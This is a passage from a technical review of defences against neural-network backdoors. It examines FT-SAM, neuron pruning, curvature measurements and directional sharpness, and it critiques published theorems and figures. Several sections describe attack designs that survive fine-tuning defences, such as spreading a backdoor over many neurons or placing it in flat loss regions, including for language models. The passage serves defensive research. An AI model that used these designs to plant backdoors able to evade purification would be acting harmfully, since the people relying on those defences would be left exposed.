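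Disabling particular neurons tests their role in a backdoor more directly than measuring their TAC or weight norm. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*. They compared the TAC of 512 neurons in backdoored and benign ResNet18 models and found much higher values in the backdoored ones. They then set the weights of every neuron above a chosen TAC threshold to zero. For each of the ten attacks in this test, some threshold gave a low ASR while keeping clean accuracy high.

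This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because it shows that those backdoors depended on their high-TAC neurons and that ordinary classification largely did not. Xu and colleagues also measured how far FT-SAM moved each neuron's weights. In a BadNets model, a few neurons changed much more than the others, which fits the pattern Zhu and colleagues reported. They also built an attack that spreads the backdoor over many neurons. Against this attack, FT-SAM changed the weights less and usually failed to remove the backdoor.

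Xu and colleagues used the true trigger in their pruning test and could check the ASR at every threshold. Iwahana and colleagues tried a version that a defender could carry out. For each class, they computed the smallest shift in the network's final features that would push every clean image into that class. A backdoor makes its target class unusually easy to reach, so they took the class with an exceptionally small shift as the target and used that shift to estimate TAC.

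Pruning a fixed share of neurons with this estimate worked poorly. With a fifth of the neurons pruned, the average ASR across six attacks on CIFAR-10 was still 46%. Plain fine-tuning afterward did not help, and in the BadNets model it raised the ASR from 38% back to 100%. Iwahana and colleagues got much better results by fine-tuning the whole model to classify clean images correctly even with the shift added to their features, which left an average ASR of 2.4%. The estimate therefore did contain useful information about the backdoor.

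Iwahana and colleagues also checked how well earlier defenses identify high-TAC neurons. They report that these defenses, including CLP, which relies on large weights, often select neurons that match TAC poorly. Reconstructive neuron pruning (RNP) was the most consistent. It selects neurons that react strongly when a model unlearns and then relearns its task, and it found many of the highest-TAC neurons on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB but few on Tiny ImageNet.

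*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) points out that TAC can mislead. A neuron may respond strongly to the trigger but have little effect on the output. A conspicuous trigger also changes activations in a benign model, so a high TAC does not by itself indicate a backdoor. The paper therefore divides each channel's TAC by its value in a benign model trained on the same data, then multiplies the result by an estimate of the channel's influence on later layers.

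This can reverse a comparison between attacks. In ResNet18 models trained on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the data poisoned, the highest TAC in the last convolutional layer was 10.7 for WaNet and 3.9 for BadNets, but the combined score, which Tajalli and colleagues average over the layer's channels, was 9.3 for WaNet and 16.2 for BadNets. TAC also varied with the poisoning rate. For BadNets, the highest value rose to 8.0 when only 0.3% of the training data was poisoned. Zhu and colleagues based their main diagnosis on a model with 10% poisoning and their norm plots on models with 5%, so the two sets of measurements may not be directly comparable.

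The choice of layer also matters. Zhu and colleagues examined the last convolutional layer because the effects of fine-tuning accumulate through the network and are easiest to see there. Iwahana and colleagues make a similar argument for measuring TAC just before the classifier. But a neuron there may have a high TAC only because an earlier layer detected the trigger and passed the signal on. Measurements from the last layer alone cannot rule out that FT-SAM, which updates every layer, removes a backdoor by disrupting that earlier detector. The last layer's activations would then return to normal even if its own weights stayed the same.

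### FT-SAM without the adaptive matrix

Removing a backdoor does not seem to depend mainly on giving large weights larger perturbations. FT-SAM does this with an adaptive matrix, and Zhu and colleagues tested the method without the matrix by running ordinary SAM on CIFAR-10. The average ASR over ten attacks was 4.19%, against 2.47% with the matrix, and average clean accuracy was 91.01%, against 92.10%.

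The matrix helps, but ordinary SAM achieved about 95% of FT-SAM's improvement over plain fine-tuning, which left an average ASR of 38.81% on the same models. The Trojan attack accounts for more than half of the gap between ordinary SAM and FT-SAM. Its ASR was 14.02% without the matrix and 4.12% with it, while the average over the other nine attacks was 3.09% without it and 2.28% with it.

The matrix lowered the ASR from 6.73% to 3.81% for LF and from 5.78% to 2.80% for SSBA, but raised it from 2.44% to 4.91% for Blended. Zhu and colleagues say that the matrix matters more for complex attacks, and they class Blended as complex. The radius was 2 with the matrix and 0.5 for ordinary SAM, and a different radius for ordinary SAM might have narrowed or widened the gap.

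These results weaken the explanation based on weight size but do not refute it. Zhu and colleagues found that ordinary SAM also perturbed large neurons more, so removing the matrix only reduces the bias toward large weights.

### Shrinking the weights directly

Zhu and colleagues also tried to shrink the weights without SAM. They fine-tuned on clean data with the usual loss plus a penalty on the sum of the squared weights:

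L(w) + γ‖w‖²

A larger γ pulls the weights more strongly towards zero. The table gives the results for Blended and LF in percent, with plain fine-tuning and FT-SAM for comparison.

| Method | Blended: clean accuracy | Blended: ASR | LF: clean accuracy | LF: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 93.44 | 97.71 | 93.01 | 99.06 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 92.48 | 82.22 | 92.37 | 93.89 |
| Penalty, γ = 0.001 | 92.77 | 74.13 | 92.40 | 85.36 |
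| Penalty, γ = 0.005 | 91.80 | 7.73 | 91.75 | 33.13 |
| Penalty, γ = 0.01 | 89.13 | 1.24 | 90.54 | 13.59 |
| Penalty, γ = 0.05 | 28.44 | 1.59 | 35.85 | 17.08 |
| Penalty, γ = 0.1 | 12.79 | 6.41 | 17.93 | 2.27 |
| FT-SAM | 92.44 | 4.91 | 91.07 | 3.81 |

Against Blended, a penalty of γ = 0.005 comes close to FT-SAM, with an ASR about three points higher and clean accuracy 0.6 points lower. Against LF, the same penalty leaves an ASR of 33%. Doubling the penalty reduces the ASR to 14%, still well above FT-SAM's 4%, and clean accuracy is also lower than with FT-SAM. A penalty of 0.05 makes the models useless. A defender who does not know the attack would struggle to choose γ, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that FT-SAM is more robust.

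The penalty removed most of the Blended backdoor with a modest drop in accuracy, even though it includes no search for nearby weights with a high loss and no flatness objective. Pulling weights towards zero can therefore partly remove a backdoor on its own. FT-SAM also lowers weight norms, so some of its success may come from the same effect.

A penalty of γ = 0.005 is equivalent to a weight decay of 0.01, a hundred times the weight decay used in the main experiments. With the same learning rate, momentum and number of updates, it would shrink the weights by about 63% if the clean loss did not counteract it.

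Even here, shrinking the weights may not directly remove the backdoor. Where normalization cancels the scale of a layer's weights, halving them leaves the predictions unchanged but doubles the gradient, so the next update is four times as large relative to the weights. A penalty that shrinks the weights can therefore speed up fine-tuning in such layers, which would also help move the model away from its backdoored state. To separate the two explanations, researchers could run FT-SAM while holding every neuron's norm fixed, or scale the norms down to FT-SAM's final values without any other training. Zhu and colleagues report neither experiment.

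### Curvature

Zhu and colleagues do not report λmax, the trace of the Hessian or any other measure of curvature for a purified model, either in their paper or in its supplement. Their evidence on how FT-SAM works consists of norms, gradients and pictures of the features and image regions the model uses.

The closest the FT-SAM paper comes to measuring sharpness is an experiment that records the average gradient norm as ρ increases. Since a weight change ε changes the gradient by about Hε, the rise in gradient norm partly reflects curvature in the direction of the perturbation. But the experiment includes only backdoored models, without clean or purified models for comparison, so it cannot show whether the backdoored models were unusually sharp or whether FT-SAM made them flatter.

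## Whether backdoored models sit in sharper minima

Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues did measure curvature, and they based their explanation of backdoors on the results. A backdoored model has to learn both the true labels of clean images and the attacker's label for triggered ones. In *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (2023), they argued that this leaves the model in a sharper minimum than clean training does, and that moving it to a flatter one removes the backdoor. In *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024), they added a theorem and a method that penalizes curvature directly.

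If backdoored models sit in sharper minima and flattening those minima removes the backdoor, that would explain why FT-SAM works. But the first claim could be true even if the second is false, so each needs separate evidence.

### Measurements on CIFAR-10

In 2023, Karim and colleagues trained PreAct-ResNet18 models on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the data poisoned and estimated the Hessian of each. The largest eigenvalue, λmax, was 573.8 for BadNets, 715.5 for Blended, 616.3 for Trojan and 564.2 for the input-aware attack. The trace ranged from about 6,600 to 8,000. A model trained without poisoned data had a λmax of 20.1. After purification with their own method, λmax fell to 2.79 for BadNets and 2.43 for Blended.

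The approximation ½ρ²·λmax estimates how much the loss rises when the weights move a distance ρ in the sharpest direction. A move of 0.1 would raise the BadNets model's loss by about 2.9, if the approximation holds that far. For comparison, guessing at random among ten classes gives a loss of 2.3. The same move would raise the benign model's loss by 0.10 and the purified model's by 0.014.

Karim and colleagues also tracked λmax during training, for a benign model and for models under four attacks. Early on, λmax was similar across the models. It became higher in the backdoored models as they became accurate on clean images and learned to follow the trigger, and the gap was wide after epoch 100, when both abilities had levelled off. During purification, λmax fell as the attack success rate (ASR) approached zero. This timing fits the claim that learning the backdoor makes the minimum sharper.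 It doesn't show that sharpness keeps the backdoor working, because any side effect of a working backdoor would appear and disappear at the same times.

The 2024 paper extends the measurements to five larger architectures with BadNets backdoors, and to a ResNet34 trained on 12 ImageNet classes under five attacks. Karim and colleagues report the same pattern in every case. The result therefore does not seem to depend on one network, but the tables give only one value for each attack and don't show how much it varies across repeated training runs.

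### Which loss the Hessian describes

A Hessian is computed from a particular loss, which depends on the images and labels used to compute it. For a backdoored model, the clean loss uses clean images with their true labels. The attacker's loss uses triggered images with the target label, which the model has learned to predict. A relabeled loss uses triggered images with their true labels, which the model almost always gets wrong. The same weights can be at a flat minimum of one loss and on a steep slope of another.

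The two papers by Karim and colleagues describe different losses for the Hessian. In 2023, they reported computing it on the clean training set. The appendix to the 2024 paper describes a mixture of clean and triggered training images, all with their true labels. Yet both papers give the same starting values of λmax for all four attacks, including 573.8 for BadNets and 715.5 for Blended. Two different losses are unlikely to give identical values, so at least one description is probably wrong or incomplete.

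FT-SAM uses only clean images, so it matters whether the high sharpness values come from the loss on clean images or on a mixture of clean and triggered ones. If they come from the clean loss, a defender could detect the sharpness and an optimizer could reduce it. If they come from the mixture, they may reflect little more than a working backdoor. In a batch with 10% triggered images, a model with an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% would misclassify every triggered image, so its weights would not be near a minimum of that loss, and it would be a mistake to call the point a "sharp minimum".

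Karim and colleagues computed each Hessian on a single small batch, with 200 images for CIFAR-10 and 50 for the ImageNet subset. The largest eigenvalue of an average of matrices is at most the average of their largest eigenvalues, so small batches tend to overstate λmax for the full dataset. This bias affects both benign and backdoored models, but it makes the absolute values hard to compare with those from other groups.

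Wu and colleagues added a sharpness analysis to BackdoorBench, using the same architecture, dataset and poisoning rate as Karim and colleagues. They estimated λmax and the trace separately on clean and poisoned samples. On clean samples, most of the backdoored models were at relatively flat points. On poisoned samples, the results varied by attack. For some fixed-trigger attacks, including the low-frequency attack (LF), SIG and Trojan, the loss surface was even flatter than on clean samples. In an earlier version of the benchmark, Wu and colleagues noted that the surface for sample-specific attacks (input-aware, SSBA and WaNet) could be very sharp on poisoned samples.

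These findings are hard to reconcile with the claim that backdoored models are sharp on clean data. For Trojan and SIG, the 2024 paper reports λmax values of 616.3 and 514.1, while Wu and colleagues found both models flatter on poisoned samples than on clean ones. "Relatively flat" does not mean as flat as a benign model, so a smaller gap between backdoored and benign models could still exist. The disagreement would also shrink if the 2024 description of the loss is correct. Karim and colleagues would then have measured sharpness using the loss on triggered images with true labels, which Wu and colleagues probably did not examine.

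### The smoothness theorem

The theorem in the 2024 paper is meant to show that a backdoored model must be less smooth than a benign one. It assumes that the loss ℓ on any training image x, and the gradient of that loss, cannot change too quickly as the weights change. For any two weight settings v and w,

|ℓ(x, v) − ℓ(x, w)| ≤ K·‖v − w‖

‖∇ℓ(x, v) − ∇ℓ(x, w)‖ ≤ L·‖v − w‖

A function that satisfies such an inequality is called Lipschitz, and K and L are its Lipschitz constants. L also limits curvature, because λmax cannot exceed L at any weight setting.

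In the theorem, L_c and L_b are the smoothness constants of the loss on clean and triggered images. According to the theorem, L_c is smaller than L_b, and the overall loss of a backdoored model is smooth with constant L_b.

Because every image is either clean or triggered, the gradient of the overall loss cannot change faster than the larger of the two constants allows. The more substantive claim is the inequality L_c < L_b, which the appendix supports with a verbal argument instead of a derivation. Karim and colleagues argue that a slight shift in the trained weights would stop the trigger from working, because the few weights responsible for the backdoor are so sensitive. The gradient on triggered images, computed with their true labels, would therefore drop from a high value to a low one, while the gradient on clean images would barely change.

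This argument assumes that a small weight change disables the backdoor. That may be true of weight changes in some directions, but plain fine-tuning changed the weights of Zhu and colleagues' Blended model only slightly, and its ASR was still 82%.

Even with that assumption, the conclusion does not follow, because the argument compares the gradients at only one pair of weight settings, and a Lipschitz constant has to hold for all pairs. Suppose the clean loss has a curvature of 1 near the trained weights and 10 elsewhere, and the triggered loss has a curvature of 5 everywhere. Near the trained weights, the gradient on triggered images changes five times as fast as the gradient on clean images. But L_c is 10 and L_b is 5, the reverse of what the theorem states.

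Even a proof of L_c < L_b would not settle which model is sharper. The constants are upper limits on λmax, and a model with a higher limit can still have a lower λmax at its trained weights. They also apply at every weight setting, so they depend only on the images and the architecture. On clean images alone, a backdoored model and a benign one of the same architecture have the same limit, L_c. The theorem therefore cannot explain why a backdoored model would be sharper on clean data, as FT-SAM would need it to be.

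Karim and colleagues acknowledge some of this gap between theory and practice. In 2023 they left the mathematical analysis to future work, and in 2024 they wrote that they had no theoretical guarantee that their method removes backdoors.

### Whether flattening removes the backdoor

The best evidence on cause and effect comes from an experiment in the 2023 paper. Karim and colleagues fine-tuned different parts of the same backdoored models on clean data equal to about 1% of the training set, and compared ordinary gradient steps with natural-gradient steps. A natural-gradient step multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each weight change affects the model's predictions. Attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy are in percent.

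| Fine-tuning | BadNets: λmax | BadNets: ASR | BadNets: accuracy | Blended: λmax | Blended: ASR | Blended: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 573.8 | 100 | 92.96 | 715.5 | 100 | 94.11 |
| Whole network, ordinary | 4.42 | 4.87 | 85.92 | 4.65 | 4.77 | 87.61 |
| Convolutional layers, ordinary | 4.71 | 5.03 | 85.64 | 5.14 | 4.92 | 87.24 |
| Last layer, ordinary | 556.1 | 98.27 | 90.17 | 541.7 | 97.29 | 93.48 |
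| Last layer, natural gradient | 2.79 | 1.86 | 88.32 | 2.43 | 0.38 | 91.17 |

Low λmax and low ASR go together in every row. Karim and colleagues conclude that when only the last layer is trained, the natural gradient escapes sharp minima that ordinary gradient steps cannot.

But none of these methods includes flatness in its objective. The natural-gradient method minimizes the usual loss plus a penalty for moving weights that matter for clean images. Ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network has no extra term, yet it cut λmax by more than 99% and removed most of the backdoor. Flatness may therefore be a by-product of fine-tuning that changes the model enough, in which case defenders would gain nothing by aiming for it. Consistent with this, when Karim and colleagues dropped the curvature penalty from their 2024 method, it still reduced the ASR for BadNets from 100% to 5.54%.

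Ordinary fine-tuning worked here, which also conflicts with Zhu and colleagues' results for Blended, where the ASR stayed at 82% with more clean data and the same learning rate and number of epochs. Fine-tuning lowered accuracy on Blended by 6.5 points in the 2023 experiment and by about one point in theirs, which suggests that it changed the model much more in the 2023 experiment.

The natural-gradient method froze every convolutional layer, so the filters that respond to the trigger stayed as the attacker had left them. Yet λmax, which Karim and colleagues computed over all the weights, fell far below the benign model's 20.1. A network can evidently have low curvature and still detect the trigger in its earlier layers. Karim and colleagues note that the purified model was flatter than the benign one but no more accurate, so purification did not simply restore the benign model's curvature.

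Greater confidence could explain part of this fall. If a model with one weight w assigns the correct class a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)), the curvature of its cross-entropy loss is p(1 − p). Raising w from 2 to 8 raises p from 0.88 to 0.9997 and lowers the curvature about 300-fold, from 0.105 to 0.0003, without changing the predicted class. Fine-tuning for 100 epochs on 500 images could likewise make a model extremely confident on those images and flatten the loss there. How much this contributed depends on which images were used to compute the Hessian. Reporting the loss next to λmax, or comparing models with equal loss, would help separate the effect of confidence from other causes of the fall.

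#### Neuron pruning

The 2024 paper also compares the group's new method with adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), which removes neurons instead of looking for a flat minimum. After ANP, λmax was 8.42 for BadNets, 8.65 for Blended, 9.41 for Trojan and 11.34 for the input-aware attack, and the ASR fell below 9% in all four. This may be a weak test of cause and effect, because ANP chooses neurons by perturbing the weights adversarially, and pruning those that react most to weight changes could well lower sharpness as a side effect.

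The numbers are also doubtful. The table's caption describes the comparison method as ordinary fine-tuning, not ANP. All sixteen values in that row for these four attacks have the same two decimals as the values for whole-network fine-tuning in the 2023 paper. For example, the λmax for BadNets is 8.42 in one paper and 4.42 in the other, and the trace is 45.36 in one and 25.36 in the other. The curvature values for the new 2024 method also match those for the 2023 natural-gradient method exactly on all four attacks, although the two methods change different weights. These matches are very unlikely to be due to chance.

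It is safer to treat the two papers as one set of measurements until somebody repeats them, and to give the ANP values little weight. Neither paper reports λmax for a model purified with FT-SAM, which is the more basic gap.

### Rescaling the weights

Even a reliable λmax can be misleading, because rescaling the weights can change it without changing any output, as in the earlier two-weight example. ReLU activations pass positive values through and set negative ones to zero, so in a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights and biases by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten can change λmax but not the outputs. A defender could make a fully purified model sharp this way without bringing back the backdoor.

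*Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) traces this objection to Dinh and colleagues (2017) and describes it as a critical limitation of the hypothesis that flat minima generalize better. In *On the geometry of flat minima*, Josz (2025) objects to the definition of flatness, writing that calling a global minimum of an overparametrized ReLU network flat currently "has no meaning". In one of Josz's examples, all the minima along a line have a λmax of 2, so they are equally flat by that measure, but only one is flat when fourth-order changes in the loss are taken into account.

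A network can also look flatter than it is. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) calls this "false flatness." The loss stays constant along directions that only rescale the network, so the Hessian has zero eigenvalues there that carry no information about the network's behavior. The paper removes those directions before measuring curvature, so the remaining curvature reflects how sensitive the predictions are to weight changes.

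When batch normalization cancels the scale of a layer's weights, halving those weights quadruples the curvature in that layer. Zhu and colleagues found that FT-SAM reduced neuron norms, which in such layers would raise λmax even if the model's behavior stayed the same. A change in λmax after FT-SAM, in either direction, would therefore not prove whether the method had found a flatter function.

The value is 616 for the Trojan model and 20 for the benign one. Scale alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference, since both models have the same architecture, but Karim and colleagues did not check this with a measure unaffected by scale.

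Adaptive sharpness, which FT-SAM uses in its search, is one such measure, but it does not remove the effect of confidence. In the one-weight example, the curvature with respect to proportional changes is w²·p(1 − p), which still falls from 0.42 to 0.02 as w goes from 2 to 8. Adaptive sharpness also depends on which images are used, as λmax does. Whether any of these measures tracks generalization remains disputed, and the doubts that Andriushchenko and colleagues raised in 2023 extended to adaptive sharpness.

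### Directional sharpness

Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026) applied an adaptive measure to backdoored models in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*. They wanted a quick test of model quality that would catch faults that test accuracy misses. They trained benign and faulty models with nearly equal accuracy and compared two measures on clean training data.

Their static measure is the adaptive sharpness ρ‖Tg‖ from the derivation of FT-SAM, with the gradient g taken over the whole training set. Their new measure, directional sharpness, records how the model responds to a short run of SAM:

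1. Draw a small batch, usually 16 images, and compute its adaptive sharpness s and its loss.
2. Take one SAM step on that batch, with a low learning rate.
3. Repeat, usually for ten steps in all.
4. Calculate log(s²/loss) for each step and take the standard deviation of the results.

A model in a broad, flat region should give steady values. In a narrow region, SAM should push the model towards steeper parts of the loss surface, and the values should fluctuate.

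Small batches can reveal differences between images' gradients that cancel out over the full dataset. Suppose half the images have a gradient of +1 and the other half −1. The full gradient is zero, so the static measure is also zero, but each image's gradient has size 1. Tan and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient of a batch exceeds that of the full dataset by more when the images' gradients differ more and when the batch is smaller. They assume that faults such as backdoors make gradients differ in this way, citing earlier observations about gradients within the target class.

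The table gives the value for the better model divided by the value for the worse one. A ratio near 1 means the measure does not separate the two, and a ratio near 0 means it separates them clearly.

| Comparison | Directional | Static adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| Benign and BadNets, VGG-16 | 0.061 | 0.587 |
| Benign and BadNets, ResNet-18 | 0.253 | 0.972 |
| Benign and sharpness-aware poisoning, ResNet-18 | 0.016 | 0.217 |
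| Benign and backdoored, small language model | 0.053 | 0.630 |
| Correct labels and 10% wrong labels, VGG-16 | 0.177 | 0.991 |
| Trained with SAM and trained with ordinary steps, VGG-16 | 0.240 | 0.812 |

In both BadNets comparisons, clean test accuracy did not distinguish the backdoored model from the benign one. Static adaptive sharpness was about 1.7 times as high in the backdoored VGG-16 as in the benign one, but only 3% higher in the backdoored ResNet-18. Both differences are far smaller than the thirtyfold difference in λmax that Karim and colleagues found between a backdoored and a benign model. The experiments differ in ways that could matter, since Tan and colleagues poisoned 1% of the data instead of 10% and their static measure uses the gradient instead of the Hessian. Still, the ResNet-18 result shows that a backdoored model can look almost as flat as a benign one on clean data.

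Directional sharpness did separate backdoored models from clean ones, by a factor of 16 on VGG-16 and 4 on ResNet-18. This is some of the better evidence that backdoors leave a trace in the clean loss surface, and it comes from a group with no purification method to promote. In a broader test on 1,152 models, the measure's rank correlation with the generalization gap reached 0.90, compared with about 0.6 for the static measures.

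A high score is not specific to backdoors, though. Wrong labels produced a similar signal. Neither model in the last row of the table has a backdoor, yet the ordinarily trained one scored about four times as high as the one trained with SAM, a gap as large as the one between the benign and backdoored ResNet-18 models. A defender who downloads a model would not know whether a high score came from an attacker or from the choice of optimizer. Tan and colleagues recommend setting the threshold with reference models of known quality for the same task, which many defenders do not have.

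They also compared two VGG-16 models after 150 epochs, one trained with SAM and the other with ordinary steps. The SAM model had higher static adaptive sharpness (0.195 versus 0.170) but lower directional sharpness (1.1 versus 5.7), and it generalized better. Training with SAM therefore does not guarantee a lower value on a static measure of sharpness, even one that closely resembles what SAM is designed to reduce. Tan and colleagues did not measure models' directional sharpness before and after purification, which would be a natural way to test whether FT-SAM makes them more stable.

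### Flat backdoors

Several results suggest that a backdoored model can sit in a flat minimum. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports Hessian values up to 77 times smaller for backdoors planted without poisoned training data than for those planted by poisoning. The sharpness that Karim and colleagues describe may therefore come from training on poisoned data rather than from the backdoor itself.

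Poisoning does not always have a large effect on weight curvature. *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (2025) found that in a logistic-regression model trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, poisoning only marginally increased the largest curvature with respect to the weights. The increase with respect to the input pixels was much larger, which makes sense because a trigger is a change to the input. SAM targets sensitivity to weight changes, which may be only weakly linked to input sensitivity in some models. However, logistic regression has no hidden layers, so it is a poor guide to how deep networks behave.

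For text classifiers, *CLIBE* (2024) reports the opposite of the sharpness claim. The paper presents a detector for backdoors in transformer models. Its appendix compares ten benign and ten backdoored models by the sum of their squared Hessian eigenvalues, and the backdoored models had significantly smaller sums. But the detector had already perturbed the weights of all twenty models, so the comparison provides little evidence about the minima that training reached.

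In their 2024 paper, Karim and colleagues tested the idea by giving the attacker the same technique their defense uses. They trained BadNets models with a smoothness penalty of increasing strength and then purified each one. All values except the penalty are in percent.

| Penalty during the attack | ASR before | Accuracy before | ASR after | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 92.96 | 1.86 | 89.32 |
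| 0.05 | 95.87 | 92.52 | 3.61 | 86.91 |
| 0.1 | 87.74 | 92.26 | 5.37 | 86.14 |
| 0.5 | 76.04 | 91.68 | 6.95 | 85.73 |

The penalty weakened the backdoor, which supports Karim and colleagues' view that smoothness and backdoors conflict. But even at the strongest setting, the trigger still worked on three out of four images, with clean accuracy only 1.3 points lower than without the penalty. Purification removed most of the remaining backdoor effect, but as the penalty grew, it left a higher ASR and reduced accuracy more. The table has no λmax for these models, so how flat the penalty made them is unknown. The test also covers only one attack, BadNets, which is among the easier ones to remove.

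*Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* (Pham, Ta and colleagues, 2024) reports that backdoors placed in flat regions of the loss surface resist fine-tuning defenses, in tests that included FT-SAM. For language models, *Broadening the Backdoor Basin* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary poisoning often leaves a backdoor in a sharp, narrow region that later fine-tuning easily moves the model out of, while backdoors in broader regions persist.

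In these two studies, the flatness of a loss that includes triggered inputs protects the backdoor. A defender with only clean images cannot measure this flatness, and FT-SAM does not try to change it. The studies also suggest another explanation for FT-SAM's success against ordinary attacks. If a typical backdoor works only within a narrow region of weight settings, any fine-tuning that moves the weights far enough in a suitable direction will leave that region, even if it doesn't reach a flat minimum of the clean loss. FT-SAM takes larger steps than plain fine-tuning, so this explanation would also give it an advantage. Comparing the two methods after both have moved the weights equally far would help show whether the search for flatness adds anything.

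## Sharpness-aware against plain fine-tuning, attack by attack

In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Zhu and colleagues ran FT-SAM and plain fine-tuning on the same backdoored models to find out whether FT-SAM removes backdoors that plain fine-tuning leaves in place. They used the same clean data, learning rate, batch size and number of epochs for both, but did not equalize how far the weights moved or how many gradients each method computed. A better result for FT-SAM would therefore show that it works better at these settings, but not why.

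The method's originators produced this evidence themselves. They chose the radius ρ for each dataset and network but report no similar adjustment for plain fine-tuning. They give one result for each case, with no spread across repeated runs.

### Ten attacks on CIFAR-10

The main experiment uses PreAct-ResNet18 models with a 10% poisoning rate and clean data equal to 5% of the training set. All values are in percent.

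| Attack | Group | ASR before | ASR, plain | ASR, FT-SAM | Accuracy before | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, all-to-one | Fixed-pattern | 93.79 | 1.70 | 1.63 | 91.82 | 90.29 | 92.21 |
| BadNets, all-to-all | Fixed-pattern | 74.42 | 1.16 | 1.03 | 91.89 | 91.07 | 91.87 |
| Trojan | Fixed-pattern | 99.99 | 35.50 | 4.12 | 93.47 | 92.59 | 92.75 |
| Blended | Whole-image | 97.71 | 82.22 | 4.91 | 93.44 | 92.48 | 92.44 |
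| LF | Whole-image | 99.06 | 93.89 | 3.81 | 93.01 | 92.37 | 91.07 |
| Input-aware | Sample-specific | 98.35 | 65.85 | 1.07 | 94.03 | 93.00 | 93.76 |
| SSBA | Sample-specific | 97.07 | 90.04 | 2.80 | 92.88 | 92.47 | 92.12 |
| WaNet | Sample-specific | 98.90 | 1.26 | 0.96 | 92.80 | 93.14 | 92.87 |
| SIG | Clean-label | 97.87 | 5.74 | 0.80 | 84.49 | 90.47 | 91.16 |
| CLA | Clean-label | 99.93 | 10.76 | 3.52 | 84.55 | 90.38 | 90.72 |
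| Average | | 95.71 | 38.81 | 2.47 | 91.24 | 91.83 | 92.10 |

On CIFAR-10, most of FT-SAM's advantage over plain fine-tuning came from five of the ten attacks: Trojan, Blended, LF, input-aware and SSBA. Their ASR averaged 73.5% after plain fine-tuning and 3.3% after FT-SAM. Plain fine-tuning already worked well against the other five (WaNet, SIG, CLA and both versions of BadNets), with an average ASR of 4.1%, compared with 1.6% for FT-SAM.

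The type of trigger doesn't reliably predict which backdoors survive plain fine-tuning. The triggers in Blended, LF and SIG all cover the whole image, but Blended and LF survive while SIG is mostly removed. Among the sample-specific attacks, SSBA and input-aware survive while WaNet does not. Zhu and colleagues call Blended, LF and SSBA complex attacks, but Blended is one of the oldest attacks and among the simplest to carry out, so they seem to mean little more by "complex" than hard to remove.

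The low ASRs after FT-SAM need a baseline too, because a model with no backdoor also puts some triggered images in the target class by mistake. At 92% accuracy, this would happen to about 0.9% of images if the errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes. After FT-SAM, the ASRs for SIG, WaNet, all-to-all BadNets and input-aware are within 0.2 points of that baseline. Those for Blended, Trojan, LF, CLA and SSBA remain between 2.8% and 4.9%. Part of the backdoor may survive in those models, or the trigger may distort the image enough to cause extra errors.

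On this dataset, FT-SAM's clean accuracy averages 0.3 points higher than plain fine-tuning's, but the difference varies by attack, from 1.9 points higher for all-to-one BadNets to 1.3 points lower for LF.

Zhu and colleagues also ran seven other defenses on these models. i-BAU, which searches for changes to the input that act like a trigger and trains the model to resist them, came closest to FT-SAM on ASR. It left an average ASR of 5.73%, but its average accuracy was 88.19%, almost four points below FT-SAM's. Fine-pruning, which removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images and then fine-tunes the rest, kept accuracy at 92.14% but left an ASR of 21.72%. The other defenses mostly ran at BackdoorBench's default settings, so they may have had less tuning than FT-SAM.

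### Clean-label attacks and the poisoning rate

SIG and CLA were easy to remove in the main experiment but harder at a lower poisoning rate. When Zhu and colleagues poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10 instead of 10%, plain fine-tuning left almost the whole backdoor in both models, while FT-SAM still removed it.

| Attack | Accuracy before | ASR before | ASR, plain | Change from 10% poisoning (points) | ASR, FT-SAM |
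|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, all-to-one | 92.35 | 89.52 | 2.50 | +0.80 | 2.12 |
| BadNets, all-to-all | 92.54 | 65.85 | 0.93 | −0.23 | 0.91 |
| Trojan | 93.61 | 99.99 | 99.87 | +64.37 | 6.84 |
| Blended | 93.66 | 94.82 | 83.63 | +1.41 | 8.27 |
| LF | 93.51 | 97.29 | 96.23 | +2.34 | 3.81 |
| Input-aware | 91.51 | 93.05 | 66.97 | +1.12 | 6.23 |
| SSBA | 93.08 | 94.09 | 83.63 | −6.41 | 3.84 |
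| WaNet | 93.38 | 97.27 | 19.96 | +18.70 | 0.80 |
| SIG | 93.29 | 95.06 | 92.41 | +86.67 | 0.61 |
| CLA | 93.47 | 99.33 | 96.29 | +85.53 | 5.70 |
| Average | 93.04 | 92.63 | 64.24 | +25.43 | 3.91 |

The average ASR after plain fine-tuning rises from 38.81% to 64.24%, and SIG, CLA and Trojan account for 93% of that rise. The average after FT-SAM rises only from 2.47% to 3.91%.

The clean-label results probably arise because a 10% poisoning rate alters every image of the target class. Turner and colleagues tested this case when they introduced the label-consistent attack. At lower poisoning rates, the attack had no visible effect on accuracy on ordinary images. When the whole class was poisoned, the model relied entirely on the trigger to recognize that class and misclassified every image of the class that lacked it.

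The starting accuracies are consistent with this explanation. A model that classifies 94% of images correctly in nine classes and none in the tenth would have an overall accuracy of 84.6%, almost exactly the starting accuracy of the SIG and CLA models. With 5% poisoning, half of the target class is unaltered, and both models start above 93%.

The 10% models therefore have much more to learn from clean data. In the benchmark comparison by Wu and colleagues, which used this same label-consistent attack, a backdoored model scored 99% on the fine-tuning images at 5% poisoning and 92% at 10%. On a clean set of 2,500 images, that is about 25 errors at 5% and 200 at 10%. The extra errors produce larger gradients. If most of them are on target-class images, they also push the model to recognize that class by its content instead of by the trigger alone.

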